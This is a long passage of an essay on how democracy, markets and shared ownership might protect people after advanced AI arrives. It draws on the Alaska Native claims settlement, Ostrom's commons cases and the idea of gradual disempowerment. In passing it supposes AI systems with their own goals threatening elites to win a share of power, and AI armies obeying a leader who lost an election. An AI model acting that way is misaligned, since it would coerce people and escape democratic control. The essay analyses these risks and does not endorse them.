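The evidence for the theory is mixed. Clarke and Stone (2006), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a flaw in the statistical method that the theory's inventors had used to separate the effect of coalition size from other effects of democracy. Most of the important findings disappeared when the flaw was corrected. Larger coalitions were even associated with lower government spending, although the theory predicts higher spending. The inventors accepted the statistical criticism but maintained that coalition size still predicts the provision of public goods.

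Even if democracies do well by their citizens, Goldstein and Salib need to know why. If the cause is the arithmetic of coalitions, it should work with any number of voters and any technology. But nobody can be sure that other causes, such as habits of citizenship or an educated workforce, would outlast the arrival of AI.

### The vote as a promise

Their next argument comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who explain why a rich elite might give poor people the vote. Suppose the poor can credibly threaten a revolution in only one year out of ten, and a successful one would be worth 10 units a year to them. In a dangerous year, the elite could promise them 20 units every year from then on. The poor would expect to receive the money only in dangerous years, or 2 units a year on average, so they would revolt anyway. If the elite gives them the vote, the poor can set taxes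 in quiet years too. Even 12 units a year would then be enough to keep the peace, and the elite would keep the rest of its wealth.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, object that this account leaves no room for rulers to buy off some of the poor. A more serious difficulty is that AI might make revolution impossible, leaving the elite with nothing to fear. Goldstein and Salib suggest that technology could also give ordinary citizens access to terrible weapons, and that AI systems with their own goals might threaten the elite and demand a share. But rulers who fear that any citizen might create a plague have as much reason to watch everybody as to pay them, and AI systems that won a share by threats would not need to pass it on to people.

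Goldstein and Salib also defend democracy as a way of correcting errors. Voters can notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge without knowing which policy is best. This becomes more valuable if dictators can live for thousands of years. It helps less with decisions that a later government can't reverse, such as launching settlers towards another galaxy at close to the speed of light.

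Goldstein and Salib concede that AI weakens another familiar argument, that large electorates can reach better judgments than individuals because many people's mistakes tend to cancel out. This advantage matters less once AI gives everybody very accurate predictions.

### States that no longer need their citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that governments have treated people fairly well largely because they needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." If AI systems do the work, fill the offices and operate the weapons, people lose that protection. The closest precedent is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue, so it asks little of its citizens and often gives them little say.

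Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue for some time, while politicians depend more and more on AI systems to write and explain laws. A generous welfare state would not solve the problem, because the state would no longer depend on the people living on its payments.

Goldstein and Salib reply that voters do not want to starve and would demand huge redistribution. People would then have plenty of money and remain the main customers, so firms would still make what people want. They also reject the comparison with oil states. The economist Hazem Beblawi, who helped develop the idea of the rentier state, had in mind governments that receive their income from abroad and need only a few citizens to collect it. Taxes on AI would instead come from citizens who owned the AI and could refuse to pay or shut it down. They add that if one company owned all the AI, a majority of voters could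 easily decide to tax it heavily or take it over.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith provide some support for this reply. They studied how governments in 108 countries facing growing unrest between 1972 and 1994 treated freedoms and services that help people organise, such as civil liberties and access to radio. Where leaders depended on very few supporters, extra income from oil or foreign aid equal to 10% of the economy was associated with a drop in these freedoms and services of about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is modest compared with the differences between countries. Where leaders depended on many supporters, the extra income had no significant effect. So a democracy that becomes rich without its citizens' work may well remain a democracy, as Norway has.

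But every country in that study needed human soldiers and officials. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a leader whose army and civil service consisted of loyal AI systems would not need a coalition. Goldstein and Salib acknowledged in the interview that such systems could make autocracy more competitive. Their selectorate argument assumes that a leader who loses an election has to leave. If an AI army keeps obeying her after she loses, her country moves from the first row of the table to the last, even though the constitution still gives everyone a vote.

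A very powerful owner raises a similar problem. Voters could break up Standard Oil because it couldn't resist the courts. But if a company's AI ran the government's payments, police and weapons, officials would have to use the company's own product to enforce a judgment against it. Goldstein and Salib's partial answer is that democracies divide power so that nobody becomes strong enough to ignore the rest. That is a reason to act while companies are still weak enough to regulate.

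Governments may also struggle to tax the income from AI. Goldstein and Salib assume that a country's own citizens own its AI, but most countries will probably rent theirs from foreign companies. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models Britain in this position. In the model, British firms deduct their AI licence fees from taxable profits, so the ordinary corporate tax collects almost nothing from the profits on AI. Only a levy on AI revenue, or a tax on the fees as they leave the country, would collect much. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) finds that automation could raise output in the European Union by 12% and still widen government deficits, because income would move from heavily taxed wages to lightly taxed capital. The deficits would be larger if foreigners owned the new machines.

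Goldstein and Salib told Forethought that inequality was a comparatively boring problem with a known solution, and that special taxes on AI were misguided. That solution may work in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, but voters in Portugal cannot take over a company in California. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI by the amount of text it processes, urges governments to pass such laws before they lose the incentive to care about their citizens. This advice is sensible even if Goldstein and Salib are right about democracies, because a tax is easier to pass before the people who would pay it become very powerful.

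### Voters who can be copied

Democracy can protect people from owners only if the owners cannot create voters they control. Raising a human voter takes eighteen years, and children often vote differently from their parents. If AIs could vote, a company could make a million of them in an afternoon and train them all to agree with it. If each one cost $10 to create and run until election day, outvoting 150 million people would cost about $1.5 billion, roughly a tenth of what candidates and their supporters spent on the 2024 American federal elections.

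Markets have no such trouble, because somebody who runs more AI agents simply has more labour to direct. In Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, Goldstein and Salib had pointed out that humans would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Liberalism Forever* allows that AI systems with goals of their own might also get the vote, which its authors prefer to handing over decisions wholesale to a superintelligence. They suggest several safeguards, most of which they would write into constitutions so that a passing majority could not remove them:

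- An AI that does what a particular person wants would have no vote, since it would only give that person a second one.
- All AI voters together could have no more than a fixed share of the total vote.
- The law could limit how many new AI systems people may create.
- New AI systems could receive randomly varied political views, or some basic liberal values.

Giving AI systems a fixed share of the votes limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. If AI systems had 20% of the votes and one company had made nearly all of those systems, a candidate with the company's support would need only 30 of the other 80 percentage points, or 37.5% of the human vote.

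The first rule is also hard to apply. A company could build an AI that obeys nobody and sincerely believes the company should pay no tax. Random variation would deal with this better, but whoever chose the range of views would have considerable power over future elections. If AI systems can suffer or flourish, a cap on their votes would need a better justification than their number. Goldstein and Salib leave that question open.

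### What counts as being better off

The market theorems that Goldstein and Salib rely on define welfare by people's preferences, so someone is better off when she gets more of what she would choose. Goldstein and Salib point out that other theories of welfare give weight to pleasure, art or friendship regardless of what people choose. They concede that, on those theories, an efficient market could leave people badly off.

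Measuring welfare by preferences can account for some of the goods that people share. Suppose a thousand families speak a small language. Each would gain $5,000 by sending its children to a school that teaches in the majority language, but each family that switches weakens the small language, which does $10 of harm to every other family. A family that decides alone will switch, but if they all do, each gains $5,000 and loses $9,990. Goldstein and Salib can treat this as an ordinary externality, and an elected government could pay for schools that teach in the small language.

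But the calculation needs a price for the language. At these figures, paying each family $10,000 to give it up would have left them all better off. Some speakers might be satisfied with the money, but others would say that no sum could replace their grandparents' language. A theory that counts only what people would accept in exchange has no good way to account for that answer. Poor families would also probably name lower prices than rich ones, as in the case of the truck and the asthmatic child.

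The measure is least reliable when someone else has shaped the preferences. An owner could fill a galaxy with minds designed to want exactly what he provides, and their lives would be close to perfect by this standard. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture has always shaped what people want, and that AI systems may come to produce much of that culture.

Goldstein and Salib accept that a future whose values never change might still be very good if its inhabitants trade in efficient markets under democratic government. They explicitly disagree with Carlsmith, who thinks good futures require at least some powerful people who are trying to do good. Markets have often served people well without much virtue on anyone's part. A baker who cares only about money may still bake good bread, though his customers learned what good bread tastes like from someone else.

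## Alaska in 1971: Native land claims turned into company shares

In 1971 the United States turned the shared land claims of Alaska's Native peoples into equal individual shares that nobody could sell. The critic of *AI 2040* would divide galaxies in much the same way. More than fifty years of results are now available from Alaska, including for children born after the division.

Native peoples had lived in Alaska for thousands of years, and neither Russia nor the United States had bought the land from them. When oil companies found a huge field on the Arctic coast in 1968, they needed undisputed title to build a pipeline. *Alaska's Conflicting Objectives*, by Worl and Kendall-Miller, describes clear title as the main goal of both the state and federal governments. Native leaders wanted secure control of at least part of the land. Their delegates accepted the settlement by 511 votes to 56.

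### What each person received

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act cancelled every claim based on earlier use of the land, along with aboriginal hunting and fishing rights. In return, Native people kept about 44 million acres, roughly an eighth of the state, and received $962.5 million. The Treasury supplied $462.5 million over about a decade, and mineral revenues supplied the other $500 million. Cultural Survival, which campaigns for Indigenous peoples, estimates that they gave up 330 million acres, which works out to about $3 an acre.

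The act created twelve regional corporations and more than 200 village corporations, under Alaska's ordinary company law, to own the land. Natives living outside the state later formed a thirteenth regional corporation, which got money but no land. Village corporations generally own the surface of their land, while the regional corporations own the minerals underneath. Each Native alive on 18 December 1971, the day the act became law, could receive 100 shares in a regional corporation, and most villagers got another 100 in their village corporation. To qualify, a person generally needed at least one-quarter Native ancestry.

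About 80,000 people enrolled, so the settlement came to roughly 550 acres and $12,000 each. *Regional Alaska Native Corporations* (2012), a study by GAO, the audit office of Congress, lists 39.66 million acres for the twelve regions. That is less than the settlement's total because another 4 million acres went to a few villages that chose to own their old reserves outright, without the money or the regional shares.

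Because some regions had oil or timber and others had little, the act makes each regional corporation share 70% of its income from timber and minerals among all twelve, according to how many people enrolled in each. If the Arctic Slope corporation, with 5% of the people, earns $100 million from oil, it keeps $30 million and gets back $3.5 million of the rest. Sealaska, in the southeast, has about 21% of the people and receives about $15 million.

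For twenty years, shareholders could leave their shares to heirs but could not sell them, pledge them for a loan or lose them to creditors. The restrictions were due to end in 1991, after which anyone could buy shares in a Native corporation.

### The 1991 deadline

As the deadline approached, an international Inuit organisation asked Thomas Berger, a former Canadian judge, to find out how the settlement was working. Berger visited 62 villages and heard from 1,600 residents, according to Conn (1985) in *Book Review of Village Journey by Thomas R. Berger*. Berger (1985), in *Village journey*, concluded that the act had endangered both the land and people's ability to live from it.

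Rural Alaska had little business, and most villagers hunted and fished for much of their food. The village corporations were supposed to make profits there with little money and no experience. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tables have turned on Alaska's natives* quotes Berger's complaint that lawyers and consultants had "flocked to the villages like scavengers", and his warning that most of the money was gone. The accounts partly support him. GAO's *Information on Alaska Native Corporations* (1983) found that 63 of the corporations that answered its survey made a profit in 1982 and 44 made a loss. An indebted village could lose its land to creditors, and after 1991 an outsider could get the land by buying the shares.

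Berger wanted the corporations to hand their land to tribal governments, whose members belong by descent and have no shares to sell. He also wanted exclusive Native hunting and fishing rights on that land. He believed Congress could order the transfer even if some shareholders objected.

Amendments that became law in February 1988 kept the corporations but changed the default. The ban on selling shares continues at each corporation until holders of more than half of all its votes agree to end it, so not voting has the same effect as voting to keep it. According to GAO, no regional corporation had lifted the ban by 2012. The amendments also let shareholders decide whether to admit people born after 1971. Congress stated that it had no opinion on how shareholders should balance individual and communal rights.

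Venetie and Arctic Village, two settlements in the northeast, had already tried something like Berger's plan. They had kept their old reserve of about 1.8 million acres, and their corporations transferred it to a tribal government. In 1986 the tribe tried to collect about $161,000 in tax from a contractor who was building a school there, and the state sued. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled for the state because the land was not "Indian country", the legal category in which tribes can tax and govern outsiders. The tribe kept its rights as a landowner but could not govern outsiders on its land. The shareholders could not give the tribe the power to tax along with the land, because they had never held that power.

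### Children born after the cutoff

Alaska Public Media's *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021) describes Gerad Godfrey, who was born in 1972 and grew up watching three older siblings collect dividends. When his father ran for the corporation's board and asked for help with the campaign envelopes, Godfrey refused because it wasn't his corporation. Justin Gatten, an Iñupiat father of four, rents an old hut outside Utqiagvik, on the Arctic coast. The village corporation received 340 square miles nearby and offers building lots to its original shareholders. Gatten doesn't qualify because his only shares are ten he inherited from his mother.

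Inheritance also undid the original equality. If two couples each hold 200 shares, one couple's only child inherits 200, while the other couple's eight children inherit 25 each. Shares carry votes, so the only child has eight times as much say over the same ancestral land, though nobody has sold anything. Inalienable claims to galaxies would become unequal in the same way unless every newborn received a new claim.

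Giving shares to people born later reduces the dividends existing shareholders can expect from a given payout. KDLG's *Bristol Bay Native Corporation opens enrollment to descendants* (2025) reports that about 86% of votes at that corporation favoured giving 20 shares to each descendant. Around 5,500 original shareholders had received 100 shares each, or 550,000 in all, and about 12,000 descendants may qualify. If they all enrol, they will hold 240,000 new shares, about 30% of the total. The same total payout would then provide about 30% less per share, though the corporation hopes its payments will grow enough to prevent a fall.

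Other corporations have found ways to soften the effect. Sealaska gave its elders 100 extra non-voting shares when it admitted descendants. Doyon, in the interior, gives a child 30 shares at birth and 70 more at 18. According to Chugach Alaska Corporation's *Opening the Rolls*, its new members will receive 50 shares in 2027, and elders among the original shareholders will receive 50 more in 2037.

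Descendants' shares usually return to the corporation when the holder dies, so it can reissue them. They work more like citizenship than property, because people receive them through descent and cannot sell them or leave them to anyone. White reports in *A Tradition of Belonging* that nine of the twelve regional corporations now offer them. Only about half a dozen of the more than 150 village corporations had issued new shares by 2021.

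Godfrey opposes issuing new shares. The original shareholders of his village corporation, Afognak, gave up early dividends to build the business, while relatives in another village spent theirs on boats and vehicles. Afognak now pays about $20,000 a year on 100 shares, and Godfrey thinks the original shareholders earned it by giving up those dividends. Joe Nelson, who chaired Sealaska's board, answered that dilution is a concern for ordinary companies, but Native corporations should act for the next generations.

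Congress has made it easier to admit descendants than to allow sales. Admission requires only a majority of the votes present in person or by proxy. At Bristol Bay, a third of all votes is enough for a valid meeting, so just over a sixth could admit the grandchildren. About 60% took part in the actual vote.

### What defenders credit to the corporations

The ANCSA Regional Association represents the regional corporations, and its *2009-2012 ANCSA Economic Impact Report* (2019) calls the act arguably the most successful settlement of aboriginal land claims anywhere. The twelve corporations had combined revenues of nearly $8.2 billion in 2010. They pay for scholarships, help families with funerals and run camps where elders teach children their language and how to prepare traditional food. At a large zinc and lead mine on land owned by NANA, one of the twelve, 55% of the workers are shareholders.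 Many corporations treat hunting, fishing and gathering as the most important use of their land.

Individual shareholders have received much less than those revenues suggest. According to GAO, total dividends on 100 shares from 2001 to 2010 ranged from $550 at one corporation to about $60,000 at another, and a typical shareholder got between $3,400 and $10,000. At most of the corporations, shareholders and their descendants made up 6% or less of the staff of subsidiaries, many of which operate far from Alaska.

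The corporate form explains only part of these results. Congress let struggling Native corporations sell their tax losses in the 1980s, when other companies generally could not, and later gave Native corporations special access to federal contracts. The land also matters. The thirteenth corporation received about $46.6 million but no land and no part of the shared mineral income, and it has been largely insolvent since 2007. Its directors blamed a lawsuit and falling property markets, so its failure doesn't prove that shareholders need land, but it weakens the case that the other corporations succeeded because money was divided into shares.

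### The earlier division of the reservations

Congress had divided Native land before, and more thoroughly. In the 1880s, members of the Cherokee, Creek and several other nations could farm and ranch the land but needed their national council's permission to sell it. *How US allotment policy devastated Native lands*, published by the Native news organisation ICT, credits these rules with supporting large cattle ranches and many small farms. The Dawes Act of 1887 and later laws split reservations into plots for individuals and families, often 160 acres each. The government sold much of the remaining land to settlers.

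Owners could not sell their plots until they got full title, which came after a set period, or earlier if officials judged them "competent". Dippel and Frye (2019), in *The Effect of Land Allotment on Native American Households*, compare this to programmes that pay people for approved behaviour, since the aim was to make households live as white farmers did. Tribal land shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy. The government had declared about 60 million of the lost acres surplus, and individual owners had sold most of the rest or lost it to taxes and debts.

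Plots that still lacked full title in 1934 have lacked it ever since. Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2019), in *The Costs of 'Tenancy in Common'*, explain that the heirs share the rent and must agree almost unanimously to sell the land or change its use. If every owner has four children, a 160-acre plot has 256 owners after four generations. The ban on selling kept the land in Native families but made it harder to use. In *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, the same economists used satellite images to compare such plots with their immediate neighbours, and found that plots with full title were 13% more likely to be developed.

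*ANCSA at 35* (2007), a defence of the Alaska settlement, calls the comparison with the Dawes Act superficial and stresses the later amendments. The Alaska corporations avoided both of these failures because no shareholder could sell land alone, and an elected board could decide how to use the land without consulting hundreds of heirs. But without the amendments, a buyer could eventually have gained control of all of a village's land by buying enough shares.

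### Goods that owners can pool and goods they cannot

Some of what Native people held in common survived the conversion to shares because shareholders could recreate it by acting together. They can keep a hunting ground whole, share oil money between regions and pay for scholarships. The galaxies full of happy civilisations that Forethought describes are also goods of this kind, since enough money will produce them. Several philosophers have described goods that money alone cannot produce.

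In "Irreducibly Social Goods" (1990), Charles Taylor contrasts a dam with a culture. A dam protects many people at once, but its value is only the sum of what it does for each of them. A culture gives people things to value that could not exist without it. In many Alaska Native communities, for example, a young hunter gives his first catch to the elders. The meat would be nourishing anywhere, but the gift is an honour only among people who understand the custom.

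Jeremy Waldron gives the example of a lively party. Each guest enjoys it partly because the others do, so nobody can calculate its value by adding up what it is worth to each guest alone. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), compares a town's water supply with a tolerant society. The water company could cut off anyone who didn't pay, but nobody could ration tolerance, because it consists in how people treat one another. Raz adds that one person's interest in living in such a society is too small a reason to impose duties on everyone else, so no individual has a right to it. Dividing the future into individual rights would therefore leave out such a society, however fair the shares were.

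These arguments do not show that ownership destroys such goods. The corporations can pay language teachers, and people can speak a language whether or not they own shares. Worl and Kendall-Miller report that Native cultures and governments persisted, although Congress had meant the corporations to assimilate their members. A galaxy owner could also share a language with her neighbours, but she could not supply it alone or buy it from people who had stopped speaking it.

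A stronger objection concerns goods that depend on nobody being able to buy them. Michael Sandel points out in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) that a hired friend is not a real friend. His best evidence is from Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that the government was considering as a site for nuclear waste. In 1993 economists asked residents whether they would accept the waste, and 51% said yes. When they added a yearly payment to the offer, only 25% agreed. Sandel thinks the money turned a civic duty into a business deal. Some residents may instead have taken the payment as a sign of danger, although the economists found little evidence for that.

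Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argues that markets mostly let people express dissatisfaction by leaving, whereas citizens express it by arguing and voting. GAO noted that shareholders in the Alaska corporations who cannot sell their shares cannot use the market to show a lack of confidence in managers. They can still stand for the board, as Hallie Bissett did. She inherited only three shares in the Cook Inlet corporation, which sometimes pay her $20 a quarter, and she won a seat. But shareholders who cannot sell do not always choose to speak. When the corporations surveyed their shareholders, only 6% to 46% replied.

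Margaret Radin's "Market-Inalienability" (1987) examines things that people may give away but not sell. The original Alaska shares fit this description closely, since a holder can give them to a child or a niece. Radin saw that letting a poor woman sell something personal may degrade it, but forbidding the sale denies her the money. Six of the regional corporations reported assets, after debts, of between $83 and nearly $1,000 a share. A shareholder could therefore have tens of thousands of dollars on paper but be unable to borrow against the shares to mend a roof. Some shareholders told GAO that this wealth had little real value to them. The ban on sales is easier to defend when people have other income, as they would in *AI 2040*.

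### Nozick's answer, and two groups it leaves out

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that private ownership leaves room for shared life. He thought people differ too much for one kind of community to suit them all, so he proposed a framework in which anyone may found a community, join one that will have them, and leave. A community could own everything in common, forbid the sale of land, or make members pay for schools in their own language. Owners of galaxies who wanted a shared life could merge their holdings and write the rules for it into a charter.

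Nozick supported this with a thought experiment. Suppose you could create any world you liked, with any inhabitants, but they could also create worlds and move to them. A world would last only if nobody in it could imagine a better one that would also last. You could not exploit the inhabitants, because anyone who contributed more than she received would be welcome elsewhere. He admitted that real people have few communities to choose from and find it hard to move.

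This is a strong answer to Taylor and Waldron, since people who value a shared practice are free to build a community around it. It works less well for people who are born into a community. Nozick conceded that children were a difficult problem and thought somebody must make sure they learn about the alternatives, even if their parents' community would rather they didn't. In Alaska, delegates accepted the settlement on behalf of everybody, but only people then alive received shares in the corporations. Before 1971 a child belonged to the village by being born there, and no adult had to give up anything to include her.

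Nozick's framework would let the shareholders decide whether to share with those children. Many chose to share, and the large majority at Bristol Bay did so against their own financial interest. But that vote came 54 years after the settlement, and people without shares could not take part. If a village corporation never admits its shareholders' grandchildren, they have no grounds for complaint under Nozick's framework.

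People who move away create the opposite problem, because they keep their shares. According to White, only about a third of Bristol Bay's shareholders still live in the region, down from more than half twenty years ago. Those who have moved to Anchorage or Seattle can therefore outvote the others on how to use the land around the residents' homes. If people could cash out their shares when they left, the corporation might have to sell land to pay them.

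The Hutterites, a Christian group who own their farms in common, give nothing to members who leave. Several men who lost their membership in a Manitoba colony after joining another church asked for a share of its property. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada turned them down because they had agreed to the colony's rules. The ruling protects the colony, but a man who would lose everything after decades of work is not very free to leave. Nozick could say that each community may set its own terms and let members decide whether to accept them, but that choice does not help somebody who grew up there and never had another home.

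Countries usually avoid both difficulties by keeping membership separate from property. A citizen's baby normally becomes a citizen at birth without reducing what anyone else owns, and a woman who emigrates keeps her house but in many countries loses her vote in local elections. A share carries both wealth and a vote, so a corporation cannot give a newborn a say without diluting other shareholders' dividends, or end an emigrant's say without taking away part of what she owns. The Alaska corporations have had to separate the two themselves, with non-voting shares for elders and shares for descendants that end when the holder dies.

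## Pastures, canals and fisheries governed by their users

Alaska's Native peoples shared their hunting grounds for thousands of years before Congress turned their land claims into company shares. Sharing has had a poor reputation since the biologist Garrett Hardin argued in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) that people who freely use a resource together will inevitably ruin it. If he was right, preserving the stars' resources would require dividing them among owners or putting them under government control.

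### Ten herders and a fine

Suppose ten herders share a pasture and each keeps ten cows. More cows mean less grass for each, so a cow is worth $200 minus a dollar for every cow on the pasture. With 100 cows, each cow is worth $100 and each herder has a herd worth $1,000. If one herder adds an eleventh cow, every cow falls to $99. His herd is now worth $1,089, a gain of $89, while the other nine herders lose $10 each. He gets all the proceeds of the extra cow and bears only a small part of the damage. The others reason the same way. By the time each keeps 18 cows, a cow is worth $20 and each herd is worth $360, yet a nineteenth cow would still bring its owner one more dollar.

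Hardin thought private property, or something like it, could save a pasture, but that pollution needed laws or taxes because nobody can fence the air. He suggested selling crowded national parks, or keeping them public and rationing entry by auction, merit, lottery or queue. He thought private property and inheritance were unjust, but better than ruin. His general remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Thirty years later, in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) conceded that he should have written about "unmanaged" commons. He still held that any managed commons was a form of either socialism or private enterprise.

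In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) doubted that these were the only choices. State control works in theory because the theorist assumes that officials know everything. In her example, two herders earn 10 each if both limit their herds and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, he earns 11 and the other loses 1. Each herder therefore always earns 1 more by overgrazing, and a fine of 2 on every offender would stop it. But if officials fine only 70% of offenders and mistakenly fine 30% of those who obey, offenders pay 1.4 on average and the obedient pay 0.6. That difference of 0.8 is less than the 1 gained by overgrazing, so both herders overgraze and pay fines as well.

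### Cows in Törbel and water in Valencia

Ostrom, who later shared the Nobel prize in economics, collected cases in which users had themselves governed a common-pool resource, one that is hard to fence off and that people use up as they draw on it. In one of her cases, the Swiss village of Törbel, with about 600 people, families own their gardens, vineyards and hayfields, but the village holds the high summer meadows and the forests in common. A rule of 1517, still in force when the anthropologist Robert Netting studied the village in the 1970s, forbids anyone to send more cows to the summer meadow than he can feed through the winter. Because winter hay is scarce, the rule limits the herds without anyone measuring the grass.

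The rule is also easy to enforce. Herdsmen look after all the cows together, and the village counts them on arrival because each family's share of the summer's cheese depends on how many cows it sends. The official who fines offenders keeps half the money. Outsiders who buy land in Törbel get no right to the meadow unless the citizens admit them. The citizens vote on the village's rules, and those who own cattle meet every year to choose officials. The villagers agreed to be coerced, as Hardin wanted, without selling the meadow or handing it to the state.

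Farmers around Valencia, in eastern Spain, have shared the water of the River Turia for more than five centuries. When the river is low, the farms along a canal take water in a fixed order. Each farmer uses what his crops need, as long as he doesn't waste any, and then the next one opens his gate. Anyone who isn't ready loses his turn, so the next farmer is usually standing nearby and will notice if the one ahead of him cheats.

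The farmers on each canal elect a chief, the syndic, who must farm land on that canal himself. Every Thursday the syndics of seven canals sit as a court outside the cathedral. No lawyers take part. A presiding officer questions the people involved in public, and the court decides on the spot. The syndic whose canal is concerned is left out of the decision.

Fifteenth-century account books from Castellón, which ran its canals in much the same way, show how well people kept the rules. About a thousand irrigators each had around 25 chances a year to steal water, and the books record about 200 thefts a year, or less than 1% of those chances. Ostrom allows that the true figure may have been several times higher, which would still be low. The usual fine was a few pennies, and two-thirds of the people fined in a year were fined only once. A farmer who normally obeyed might steal water one night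 to save dying vegetables, and a ruinous fine could have made that farmer an enemy.

### A beach in Sri Lanka

Ostrom chose these cases because they had lasted, so they do not show how often self-government succeeds. She also described failures, including one at Mawelle, on the south coast of Sri Lanka, where fishermen took turns casting large nets from the beach. Each net had eight owners, who hauled it in together and divided the catch. While there were about twenty nets, everybody made a reasonable living.

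But a man with one share received 1/160 of the yearly catch, and two sons who inherited it would get 1/320 each. If one of them helped make a twenty-first net instead, he would get 1/168. Many young men did this. In 1933 the government limited the nets to the 32 already in use but did not enforce the limit, and by 1945, after a new road and an ice factory had raised the price of fish, there were 71. In the 1960s two local faction leaders used their influence with politicians to add 24 more, bringing the total to 108. The older owners tried to keep the new nets out by restarting the rotation before the new nets' turn came. In 1966 the crews fought at sea, and police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets could fish.

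The fishermen understood what the extra nets would do to their incomes. They had a good system for taking turns, but they could not keep newcomers out once politicians wanted the newcomers' votes. Every commons inside a larger state faces this danger, and an interstellar commons would too if some government or company were much stronger than its members.

### Eight principles and 77 cases

Ostrom found seven design principles that her lasting cases shared, and an eighth in the larger ones. None of the clear failures in her book had more than three of the eight. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the principles on 77 cases from later research. They split the principles on boundaries, suitable rules and monitoring into two parts each, so the table has eleven rows. A case supports a principle if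 the users followed it and succeeded, or didn't follow it and failed.

| Principle | Cases for | Cases against |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows who may use the resource | 53 | 10 |
| Everyone knows where the resource begins and ends | 29 | 13 |
| The rules suit local conditions | 25 | 5 |
| People who take more also contribute more | 20 | 2 |
| Most users can help to change the rules | 36 | 13 |
| Somebody keeps watch on the resource and its users | 50 | 13 |
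| The people who keep watch are users, or answer to them | 35 | 3 |
| Penalties start small and grow with the offence | 25 | 11 |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 32 | 10 |
| The government lets users make their own rules | 35 | 16 |
| Large systems contain smaller groups that run their own affairs | 34 | 17 |

At least twice as many cases support each principle as contradict it. The two principles with the best records concern fairness and accountability more than strictness. But the number of cases varies by principle because many researchers did not report on all of them, and a good record does not prove that a principle causes success. A study of 95 forests in the Indian Himalaya found that those with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards once a forest had already deteriorated.

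Cox and colleagues accept that the list is incomplete. Several researchers they reviewed found that contact with outside markets weakens cooperation, partly because people who can earn a living elsewhere depend less on the shared resource. In *AI 2040*, everyone receives a large dividend, so hardly anybody would depend on a galaxy the way a Törbel family depended on its cows.

### Who would invest in a shared star

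Goldstein and Salib prefer private claims partly because they expect common ownership to weaken people's reasons to invest. If a farmer manures a field that anyone may use, other people's cattle benefit. Ostrom agrees about fields open to everybody, but villagers who own a meadow together can exclude outsiders and so keep the benefits of their work. Törbel's villagers weeded and manured their meadow, built roads to it and repaired avalanche damage, usually contributing in proportion to the number of cows they sent. Some Japanese villages recorded who turned up for shared work and punished anyone who stayed away without a good excuse.

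Commons have property rules of their own. Members may use the resource and exclude strangers, but usually can't sell their part to whomever they like. Netting noticed that the same village kept vineyards privately and meadows in common for at least five centuries, so the villagers evidently weighed private against common ownership. Common ownership suited land that had a low or unreliable yield, was hard to improve, and could be used well only in large pieces or by people working together.

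By that test, a star ringed with solar collectors is more like a vineyard, since its owner can improve it a great deal. The thin gas between the stars is more like the high meadow. A future that followed Törbel's example would have both private and common property, and the people living there would choose between them case by case.

Shared ownership can also include a market. By the mid-twentieth century, water companies and landowners around Los Angeles were pumping so much groundwater that seawater was in danger of seeping in underground. In three of the basins they negotiated limits on pumping and could then sell their pumping rights, though nobody owned the basins. American law on space mining likewise lets companies own the ice they extract but not the crater it came from, but it sets no limit on the total they may take.

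Commons can be slow to change, however. When wages rose in Switzerland, villages that needed everyone's consent to change their rules adapted more slowly than the others. An owner who can act alone has an advantage when speed matters.

### Billions of members, and members who can be copied

Ostrom studied groups of 50 to 15,000 people, each within one country, who relied heavily on a renewable resource. In an article for Econlib, Hardin argued that human psychology limits the size at which sharing works. Ostrom's cases suggest why, since members knew one another, met constantly, could see what others took and could easily punish each other.

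A list of billions of members is possible, as India has shown by registering more than a billion people for identity numbers. Newcomers are the bigger problem. Hardin's essay was mainly about population, and he thought it disastrous to give everyone born a right to the commons while leaving people completely free to have children. An AI system that can copy itself would raise the same problem much faster. The Japanese villages gave rights to households instead of individuals, so a family of ten got no more winter fodder than a family of three, and a household could not split in two without the village's permission.

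A similar rule could treat all the copies of one system as a single household, as a reader of *AI 2040* suggested for people who copy themselves. This would remove the incentive to make copies to claim more. But a thousand copies that had grown into different individuals would have to live on one share. Commons have often disadvantaged people who were not full members. In parts of Switzerland, for example, poorer residents had little or no use of the village's shared land.

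Neighbours could probably see how much energy a distant settlement was using. If its collectors surrounded a star, a telescope could detect the dimmer starlight and the collectors' heat years later. That would be enough to enforce a limit on energy, but not to tell whether the settlers were using it to run a library or to torment simulated minds. Inspectors on the spot could find out, and AI systems might inspect far more thoroughly than a farmer watching a water gate. Judging by the 2010 review, it would matter a great deal whether those inspectors answered to the users.

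Distance weakens repeated contact the most. Even the nearest star is a little over four light-years away, so a question sent there from Earth would take about eight and a half years to get an answer. Two settlements that far apart could have exchanged about 70 questions and answers since irrigators near Valencia wrote down their canal rules in 1435. An irrigator in Castellón had that many chances to cheat or behave well in three years. Copying also weakens repeated contact, because somebody could create an AI agent for a single deal and delete it afterwards. People would have to attach the agent's reputation to whoever made it.

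Longer lives would help somewhat. The irrigators and herders Ostrom studied protected their reputations partly because they expected their grandchildren to farm the same land. Settlers who expected to be neighbours for a million years would have more to lose from a bad reputation, if news of their actions arrived in time to matter.

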